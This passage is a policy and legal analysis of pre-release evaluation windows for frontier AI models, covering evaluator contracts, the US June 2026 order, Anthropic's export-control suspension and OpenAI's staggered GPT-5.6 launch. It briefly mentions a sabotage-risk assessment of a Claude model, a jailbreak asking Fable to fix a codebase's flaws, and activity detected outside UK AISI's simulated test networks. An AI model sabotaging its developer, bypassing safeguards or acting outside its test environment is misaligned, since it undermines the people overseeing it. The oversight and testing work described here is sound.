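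A clearer contract would let the evaluator keep ownership of its existing tests and any general method it develops during the waiting period. The developer would keep control of secrets about its own model. Without that ownership, evaluators would have a reason to save their best new ideas for other work, and the public would find it harder to compare models from different companies.

### Publication and redaction

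OpenAI's published terms require evaluators to get written approval before publishing. They also treat unreleased models, and everything evaluators learn from them, as confidential. One excerpt lifts this restriction for results from the public version. But the definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots", so an evaluator who tested an early checkpoint or a helpful-only model may still need permission after launch.

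METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under such terms. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its report only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of that review. But METR also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on private information, and that they shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Putting the informal understanding into the contract would remove much of the problem. The contract could limit redactions to named kinds of confidential information, set a deadline for the review and require the developer to mark every redaction.

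Readers of a redacted report still can't tell whether the missing text would change their minds. In March 2026, Anthropic let METR read the unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR then assessed the redactions, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them (METR, 2026). An evaluator could do the same for a rival evaluator's report.

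OpenAI's terms have loosened somewhat for its embedded assessors. In the older contract excerpts, the contract's own terms were confidential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may now publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, under what it calls "meta-transparency" rights. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the programme seems much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. Even if that is right, the right to describe restrictions at least lets readers give less weight to a report when the assessors saw very little.

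### Payment and conflicts of interest

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside evaluators, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and tokens.

An evaluator that refuses a company's money is still not fully independent, because it needs the company's permission to test the next model. Its staff may also hope to work at the company one day. The field is small, and their most likely next employer is often a company they have tested. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* therefore include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

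An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into a common fund for assessments. It suggests that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI could provide the first money through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body they founded. No single developer could then stop paying an evaluator after a bad report. But the companies together might still prefer lenient evaluators, so people outside the industry would need to choose who gets the money. The fund also wouldn't guarantee evaluators access to the models.

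### Reporting a dangerous finding

Suppose an evaluator finds, two days before launch, that a model can reliably take over hospital networks. The evaluator will tell the developer, who may disagree about how serious the finding is. The contract excerpts OpenAI has published allow disclosures required by law or court order but contain no general exception for warning a government about a danger, so an evaluator who warned an official could breach its contract.

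Developers can reasonably want some control over how findings are disclosed, because the first result may be wrong and attackers could learn what to try from a public warning. A workable clause might require the evaluator to report a finding to the developer within 24 hours, and allow the evaluator to tell a named government office if the two still disagree two days later. The clause would also need to protect the evaluator from retaliation, because the developer could respond by cancelling all future access.

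Accidents during testing also have to be reported quickly. UK AISI detected the activity outside its simulated networks on 28 July and told OpenAI six days later, on 3 August, a delay longer than some entire sharing windows. OpenAI says it will set clearer rules for notification. Developers should also tell evaluators if they see the model misbehave inside the company during the window, since the evaluators may be looking for that behaviour.

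### Classified tests and trade secrets

Government evaluators also have secrets to protect. A test question about a nerve agent may reveal a weapons secret, and a developer that has seen the questions could train its next model on them. An agency therefore can't send classified questions to a developer's ordinary servers. Either the developer installs its model on a government system approved for classified information, which exposes the weights to more people, or it builds its own approved system and employs staff with security clearances to run it.

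The results may be secret as well. Under the June order, agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers may learn little about how the government evaluated their models, and notes that the order sets no deadline for a response. Because developers need to know about a weakness to repair it, the agency could give the details to the company's cleared staff, and give everyone else a short summary that names the type of attack and the safeguard that failed.

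The White House order makes early access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but defines none of them. Insider risk is the danger that someone with legitimate access will steal or misuse the model. An agency could reduce it by admitting only a few people, logging what they do and requiring two of them to approve any file transfer. The nondisclosure terms should also bind contractors, and officials who later take jobs with a rival developer.

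The contract should specify whether officials can use the model for anything except testing, and when their access ends. An agency that receives a model that is very good at hacking may want to keep it for its own operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum, signed three days after the order, that directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

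A company can't sue the government for breaking the order, because the order creates no enforceable rights. For legal protection, it would need a separate contract, or it could rely on older laws such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. Neither a contract nor these laws would stop a hacker, and the Congressional Research Service points out that federal systems holding sensitive details of several models could become a target.

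The US Freedom of Information Act gives developers a fair amount of protection, because it exempts properly classified information, trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A written promise of secrecy would therefore strengthen a developer's case. The commercial-information exemption is less certain to cover an agency's own analysis of a model, because it applies to information the agency obtained from someone else.

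UK AISI is part of a government department, so Britain's Freedom of Information Act applies to it. The act has exemptions for information received in confidence and for commercial interests, but officials must weigh the commercial exemption against the public interest in disclosure. In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to protect confidential information, including what developers submit under the EU Code. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, warns that a litigant might also subpoena the data on software flaws that companies share with the clearinghouse created by the June order.

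### Coordination inside a government

The June order involves the NSA, the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), NIST and several White House offices. If each contacted the developer separately, the developer's engineers would answer the same questions several times and more people would learn its secrets. A single point of contact for the agencies could collect their questions, arrange access and send back one set of findings. The developer would need its own contact with enough authority to get a broken connection fixed the same day.

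The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not make clear who should do some of the technical work, such as developing the benchmark. One sensible division would be for the NSA to run the classified cyber tests and for CISA to pass warnings to hospitals and utilities. CAISI could run the unclassified tests and act as the point of contact, since it already has agreements with the main developers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

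CAISI would struggle to do all this with $10 million a year. Assuming an experienced evaluator costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, its entire budget would cover 40 people. UK AISI's budget is about eight times as large and would cover about 320. Both institutes also have to pay for computing and outside research, so they could afford fewer people than this.

More money wouldn't solve the problem quickly because security clearances often take months, so an agency can't wait until a model arrives to start hiring. The order provides no new money, and by July 2026 the Treasury hadn't specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The Federation of American Scientists wants to use federally funded research centres as assessors. This would add capacity, since the centres already employ technical staff under defence contracts, and government agencies would still make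 the final decision about each model.

### Could rival developers agree on a common window?

A developer that waits 20 business days may lose customers to one that doesn't, so waiting would be easier for each developer if all of them did it. But competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the EU and Britain have similar rules.

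How a court would view an agreement between developers depends largely on its terms. If OpenAI and Google privately promised not to launch before 1 June, a court would probably see a deal to limit competition. It would have more reason to accept a published safety standard that gives evaluators at least 20 business days, because each developer could still choose when to start its evaluation period and could launch before the others. Even then, a court could ask whether a shorter period would have protected the public equally well. Developers should also tell only their evaluators when they plan to launch.

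The Frontier Model Forum gives companies a place to discuss such a standard, but trade associations have no general exemption from competition law. The forum's report on outside assessments, Frontier Model Forum (2025), describes its members' practices "where appropriate", which falls well short of a common waiting period. The forum could publish template contract terms for companies to adopt or ignore with fairly little legal risk, but punishing members that launched early would be much riskier.

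A government convener helps if it has legal power to protect the agreement, because having officials host a meeting doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and state whether it currently intends to challenge it. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection by giving companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement approved under it. The government used that section during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

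Ropes & Gray says the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may give companies antitrust protection when they exchange qualifying security information through the clearinghouse. This protection could cover sharing details of a software flaw, but probably not a promise to delay a launch. The act lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 before Congress revived it, so companies would have to check that it is still in force.

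Developers can avoid most of the problem by each making a separate agreement with the government, as the June order envisages. If the government offers every company the same 30 days and each decides alone, the companies haven't agreed on anything with one another. The problem returns if a developer will sign only if its rivals do too.

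## What does the US 30-day framework ask, and has it stayed voluntary?

The June order lets developers choose whether to give the government a model, and it expressly rules out a licensing requirement. But ten days after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used a different power to force two of Anthropic's models off the market, and two weeks after that OpenAI held back a model at the government's request. Officials finished designing the voluntary process at the end of July but have kept the text secret, so outsiders must judge how voluntary it is mainly from what happened in June.

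### What section 3 contains

Section 3 of the order, as published by the White House, covers unreleased models. It gives three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the process. They are the Treasury, the Defense Department (the order uses its newer name, the Department of War) acting through the NSA, and Homeland Security acting through CISA. They must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department acting through NIST. CAISI is part of NIST, so it does not lead any part of the new process.

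The departments first have to build a classified benchmark of cyber ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that decision after consulting several other officials, a shorter list that doesn't include NIST. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides which models pass it. A separate clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, without naming an agency. The NSA probably does both, since it would be odd to set a secret threshold and leave another agency to apply it.

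The threshold measures only cyber ability, so section 3 would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements. Wilson Sonsini points out that developers can do little to contest a designation, because the record is classified and the order doesn't define the standard.

A developer that joins can ask whether a model under development passes the threshold, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get the model next. The order doesn't let officials demand changes or extend the 30 days. It also doesn't specify what happens if they find something alarming, or who decides if the developer and the government disagree about a partner. Before the order, companies chose their own partners, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing.

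The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", not when it releases the model to the public. The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. Much of the coverage got the end point wrong. For example, the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* describes 30 days of access before public release. The Congressional Research Service gives the correct end point.

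Because the order sets no limit on the partner phase, the public may wait much longer than 30 days. A company that earns most of its money from ordinary customers will care more about the length of the partner phase than about the initial 30 days.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This only limits how officials may interpret section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws. An official who wants a model off the market would therefore have to rely on those laws rather than the order.

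An article in Just Security argues that the order couldn't have created a licensing requirement by itself, because it cites no statute that would allow one. Another Just Security article notes that section 3 still builds much of what a compulsory system would need, above all a government benchmark for determining when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

### The May draft

In May the administration had considered something closer to a licence. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order that would let developers release risky models only "after they've been proven safe", and compared this to drug approval (quoted in RealClearMarkets, 2026). A draft from that month allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry reportedly wanted 14 days.

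Trump withdrew an earlier version of the order without signing it and said it "could've been a blocker" to American AI development, according to the Hoover Institution. He signed a later version after nearly two weeks of delay. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets the result as a sign that the administration still had little interest in regulating AI.

Ninety days is about 64 business days, more than three times the 20 that the EU Code gives as an example. Fourteen days is 10 business days, which is what METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. The final figure of 30 days is much closer to what the industry wanted. But the cut only guarantees that trusted partners get the model sooner. It doesn't shorten the trusted partners' phase, so the public could still wait 90 days.

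Free-market groups were relieved but a little suspicious. In *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the absence of licensing but warned against turning voluntary collaboration "into an unofficial system of AI governance". Two weeks later, that warning seemed more justified than the "light-touch" label.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

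Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government among the outsiders that tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. American officials therefore had something like a sharing window before release. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration also tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

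At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. The directive required it to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Export controls can apply inside the United States because American law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic said the only way to be sure of complying was to disable both models for everyone.

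A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, later sued for records about the voluntary framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and that no one had ever used this export power to control access to an AI model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also calls the directive an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

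The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It understood that they were worried about a jailbreak that involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws, and Anthropic found that other public models could detect them without a jailbreak. Transformer reports that the tip apparently came from Amazon.

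The official who spoke to Axios gave a broader reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, possibly within a few weeks. Anthropic could have solved the jailbreak with better safeguards, if that was the main problem. But if the main problem was the government's own networks, Anthropic could only wait, and the directive was a forced version of the head start that Glasswing gave to software companies. The controls lasted 18 days and Fable came back with tighter guardrails, which fits either explanation.

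Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that no company's safeguards are perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it repeated its view that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in statute.

Mythos 5 returned first. Protect Democracy alleges that only "trusted partners" designated by government agencies could use it at first, and that neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them are public. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

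### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still under export controls, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three versions, of which Sol was the strongest. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Sam Altman called this "bad news" on social media and said OpenAI had planned an open launch.

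About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for a month and thought it might have to stagger the launch, but hadn't expected officials to approve each customer. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes the process as OpenAI sending names and the government giving feedback. OpenAI's own announcement says only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government".

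The security case for restricting Sol was reasonable but not overwhelming. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level in its own safety rules. The company said it was phasing the release partly because tests can't capture every way people might use a model, so it had some reason of its own to go slowly.

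It is less clear why the preview also covered Terra, since OpenAI described it as performing about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale. Terra may have been included because all three versions got noticeably better at cyber tasks when they reasoned for longer. The government may also have found it simpler to treat the family as one release.

OpenAI said it didn't want this to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. It agreed because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

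If the month of previews counts as the government's window, the two phases together lasted about six weeks, which shows that a public launch can come well after the 30 days end. The comparison is rough because some of the previews were meetings at the White House, and the public accounts don't show how long officials could test the model.

Officials kept their role in choosing customers after the launch. CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and of OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak (cited in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

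### A framework that outsiders can't read

The administration said the three departments had met their deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that on 3 August a White House official confirmed the framework was final but wouldn't describe it. The Protect Democracy complaint quotes an official who told Axios that just because things were unclassified didn't mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

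White House staff met companies the next day to go through the text. Three unnamed sources told Axios that only companies in the process would see the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Keeping the details private doesn't breach the order, which makes the benchmark classified and doesn't require anyone to publish the framework.

The secrecy leaves some basic facts unknown. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the framework as covering models whose developers don't release their code. Axios, however, reports that open-source models came up at the August meeting and that staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive supports such models, took part. If the framework excludes open-weight models, it misses the releases that most need testing beforehand. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article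 in the legal publication Lawfare, adds that outsiders don't know who may read the framework or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Officials have good reason to keep the benchmark's questions from developers, but that reason doesn't apply to the procedure. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a rough screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether to expect a review. A small company that wasn't at the August meeting currently has no public way to find this out.

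Protect Democracy requested the records on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The defendants are the Treasury, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, the White House science office and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The group said it was seeking only the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the way officials choose partners, not the classified benchmark.

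The framework was still unpublished when CBS News covered it again on 10 September. The government then released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) shows in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. In mid-September, Protect Democracy agreed to narrow its request to four kinds of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government still declined to hand over the key documents.

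In a letter of 30 October, the government said it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. It had to list and describe them for Protect Democracy, however, and the list is the best public evidence about the process. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

| Record | Date | Length |
|---|---|---:|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July 2026 | 7 pages |
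| Draft executive order on AI security, with a discussion of legal authority | 24 May 2026 | 7 pages |
| 28 emails and letters telling developers which trusted partners the government had cleared | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 pages |

The most important evidence is the 28 messages, which show that officials cleared particular partners for early access. The press accounts of GPT-5.6 were therefore more accurate than OpenAI's careful wording. The first message dates from the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, more than a month before the framework existed, so officials began clearing partners before they wrote the rules for it.

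The government gave several reasons for withholding the records, including national security and commercial confidentiality. It said the partners' names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director. That is a fair reason to withhold the names, since publishing them would show anyone who wanted to steal access to a powerful hacking model which companies to target. But it doesn't explain why the criteria for choosing the partners should be secret.

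The national security claim over the framework itself seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August that it was unclassified. Perhaps someone classified part of it later, or the official was speaking loosely. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claims. As far as is publicly known, the framework was still secret in early December.

### Is this licensing in practice?

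Adam Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now has the equivalent of a licensing system because it sets a secret standard, decides who gets a model early and tells the company when it may sell the model to everyone. No law requires companies to ask for permission, but Conner thinks they will treat a request as an order after what happened to Anthropic. He calls the export controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". Conner also wrote the Lawfare article, which makes the same argument.

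Dean Ball advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and says events have confirmed this. Ball's main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. The framework may have clarified this for the companies allowed to read it since Ball wrote in June. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly described a "shadow AI policy" made up of separate interventions without clear rules.

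Conner is partly worried about who holds the power. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic in court for months over limits on the military use of the company's models, so officials could present retaliation against Anthropic as a security decision. Conner also imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under secret rules the public might not find out if it did.

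Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Transformer also says that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but objects that this was an arbitrary way to provide it. Many critics are therefore arguing for a better licensing system, or something close to one. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided that the government discloses its reasons and courts can review them.

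In its defence, the administration can point to the order, which disclaims any licence and sets no penalty for staying out. OpenAI also described its cooperation as voluntary. The security concern was real, since these models were much better at hacking than earlier ones and federal networks weren't ready for them. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, which fits a government that wanted time for repairs better than one that wanted permanent control.

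Fable's launch also supports the administration's case. Anthropic lawfully released the model after officials asked it to wait, which a real licensing system would have prohibited. The Commerce Department had to use a separate power to respond, and that power formally covered only foreign users. In Transformer's view, officials knew that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. That seems likely, but it is a guess about what they intended.

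The dispute is easier to judge if the documented facts are kept apart from the rest.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users | Anthropic's statement, confirmed by an official to Bloomberg Government | Documented |
| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request | OpenAI's announcement | Documented |
| Officials cleared individual partners | The government's own list of withheld records | Documented, but names and criteria are secret |
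| Officials asked Anthropic to pause before using export controls | One unnamed official, through Axios | Reported |
| Anthropic and OpenAI need approval for their partner lists | Two unnamed people, through CNBC | Reported, and the White House says participation is voluntary |
| Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply | Protect Democracy's complaint | Alleged |
| Officials used export controls to punish Anthropic | The order of events and the earlier dispute | Inferred |
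| OpenAI agreed because it feared the same treatment | The two-week gap between the events | Inferred |
| A developer can decline and launch a covered model freely | No known example since the framework took effect | Untested |

Conner writes that OpenAI certainly "took note" of what had happened to Anthropic. That is very likely true, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed out of fear. OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government since about late May, before the directive, and already thought it might have to stagger the launch. It also sells to the government and had other reasons to stay on good terms with it. By late June the restrictions were tighter, and OpenAI accepted limits it openly disliked. Its remark about the strongest path to a broad release suggests it expected a longer delay if it refused.

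The Congressional Research Service, which has no side in the dispute, suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic suspension affects the industry's compliance with the order, and notes that the voluntary structure could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part. The suspension makes such refusals less likely. Even if no official threatens it, a developer that stays out now has to wonder whether the government will act after launch, when withdrawing the model would hurt it far more than a month's delay.

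Taking part is therefore still voluntary in law, but declining looks risky. The evidence for calling the arrangement "licensing" is mixed. The government's list shows that officials control who receives a model early, but not that they can decide whether the public ever gets it. The best evidence that they can is the green light for GPT-5.6, which concerned one company and came before the framework was finished.

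The 28 withheld messages could partly settle whether the framework has stayed voluntary. If officials cleared nearly every name within a day or two, the process requires little more than notifying the government and waiting briefly. If they often removed companies from the lists without giving reasons, companies need something close to a licence to become early customers, even though the models themselves don't need one. A developer that declined to join, launched a covered model anyway and heard nothing from the Commerce Department would also be evidence that the framework is voluntary.

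## What legal authority would a compulsory window need?

A developer that ignores the June 2026 order and launches a covered model breaks no law, because the order sets no penalty for refusing. Congress would almost certainly have to pass a statute to make the waiting period compulsory. Existing laws let officials demand some information and restrict some transfers, but none gives them a general right to obtain powerful models and delay their launch for testing.

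### What a president can order alone

An executive order is an instruction to the executive branch. The president can use one to direct the NSA to build a benchmark or CAISI to offer testing, but can impose duties on a private company only if the Constitution or an act of Congress grants that power. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, even though the army needed steel, because neither the Constitution nor a statute authorized the seizure.

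Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would immediately frustrate a permit system that lacked plausible backing in a statute, and that even a Supreme Court friendly to Trump would be reluctant to uphold one. An old law with broad wording probably wouldn't provide enough backing. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and deciding when the leading AI companies may sell their products would probably count as one.

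The government has more freedom as a customer. Agencies could refuse to buy AI services from any company that doesn't submit its models. But a developer can give up federal contracts, and some have none. The condition also has to relate to purchasing. When President Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, several appeals courts held that procurement law probably didn't authorize the requirement.

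Officials can also ask developers to cooperate voluntarily. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, an AI task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Companies may well comply, but such a deadline binds them only if a statute or contract backs it.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends goods, software or technology abroad. It is the main statute behind export orders like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June. The department can move quickly, and the statute exempts it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

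The act probably covers model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. It is less clear whether the act covers hosted models. A foreign customer who uses Claude receives answers while the weights stay on the server, and the department's older guidance on cloud computing treated remote use of software as different from exporting it. Anthropic might therefore have had a good case against the June directive, but it complied.

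Even where the act clearly applies, it controls transfers to foreigners, so a developer that checked its customers' nationality could release a model only to Americans without having to let the government test it. The department could make testing a condition of an export licence, which would put heavy pressure on a company that wants to sell worldwide. But the current regulations generally don't cover software that anyone may freely download, so a developer that publishes its weights may avoid them altogether. Removing that exemption would help the regulations cover the releases that are hardest to undo, but it would also invite a serious free-speech challenge.

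### The Defense Production Act

Biden based the 2023 reporting requirement on the power to collect information under the Defense Production Act. Section 705 lets the president require reports and inspect a company's records, premises and property when that is needed to administer the act. Officials could argue that testing a model counts as inspecting property. That reading is possible but strained, and it still would not let them delay the model's release.

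Title I of the act lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers. The Commerce Department could perhaps use it to order paid early access to a model, much as the government got priority for medical supplies during the pandemic. But a priority order wouldn't stop the company from serving other customers an hour later. Title I also lets the president allocate materials and services, but the president can control the general civilian market for a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence. A developer can copy a model almost for free, so it would be odd to call one scarce. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

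An administration that combined these laws could get reports, early access and control over foreign sales. It would still have no clear power to delay a launch inside the United States.

### Is releasing a model speech?

A statute would provide the authority, but a developer could still challenge it on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. The nearest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online, and a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Because the law targeted what the program did, the court applied a more lenient test than it would have for a ban on an opinion.

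Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is. They are billions of numbers that nobody can read for meaning, though researchers publish and study them. A developer could answer that people use models to write and learn, and that the First Amendment protects the tools of speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. But that tax singled out the press, while a testing rule for models that can break into computers would apply because of the risk of break-ins.

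The developer of a hosted model doesn't publish the weights, so the free-speech argument is about the model's answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said in 2025 that she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Other judges may disagree, especially if users claim a right to receive the answers. A developer also chooses a model's tone and values, and those choices look more like an editor's work than the weights do.

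Courts will probably find some protected speech in a model release, particularly when the weights are open, but they could still uphold a compulsory window. In 2025 the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and upheld the law anyway. The Court accepted Congress's concern about China collecting Americans' data, a reason that didn't depend on what people said in their videos. It didn't rely on the classified evidence the government had submitted.

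### Approval rules and short waits

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens, instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The closest parallel to blocking the release of a dangerous model came in 1979, when a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order.

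If releasing a model is speech, a rule that nobody may release one until an official approves it looks a lot like a prior restraint. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel struck down export licensing for encryption code partly because officials had too much discretion and applicants had no firm deadline or access to a court. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one, so *Bernstein* isn't binding. But the panel's objections would apply fairly well to a licence based on a secret benchmark.

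Courts have accepted some systems of advance review. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, requires the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected, and any restraint before the court rules must be brief. Later cases give a rough idea of how brief. The Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance under which officials could take 50 to 57 days before going to court. In a case about photographs that customs officers had seized as obscene, the Court allowed the government 14 days to start proceedings and 60 more to finish them. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit rule for large events in parks that gave officials up to 28 days. Those permits didn't depend on what anyone planned to say, so the Court didn't require the full *Freedman* procedure.

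A 30-day wait that ends automatically is close to the park rule, especially if evaluators test only what a model can do. Nobody has to persuade an official, and everyone knows the date the launch can go ahead. Developers plan launches months in advance, so they have less need than protesters to speak spontaneously.

There are good replies to this argument. The Supreme Court has said that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury, and in 2002 it struck down an Ohio village's permit requirement for door-to-door canvassing even though the permit was free and officials routinely granted it. The events of June 2026 might also lead a court to doubt that a company was really free to launch once the 30 days ended.

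A short waiting period for hosted models with strong hacking abilities would probably survive a court challenge. A waiting period for open weights is less certain to survive because publishing them is closer to traditional speech, though the government also has a stronger reason to test them before release. An open-ended approval rule with a vague standard would be the easiest for courts to strike down.

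Developers might also object that compulsory access takes their trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, but that the government can require a pesticide maker to submit secret data as a condition of selling its product if the terms are clear beforehand. Monsanto had a better claim over data it had submitted under an explicit promise of confidentiality. Congress should therefore write the disclosure rules into the statute before any developer submits anything.

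### How merger review works

The United States already has a compulsory waiting period for large corporate mergers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a deal above a set value ($133.9 million in 2026, with some exceptions) must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days.

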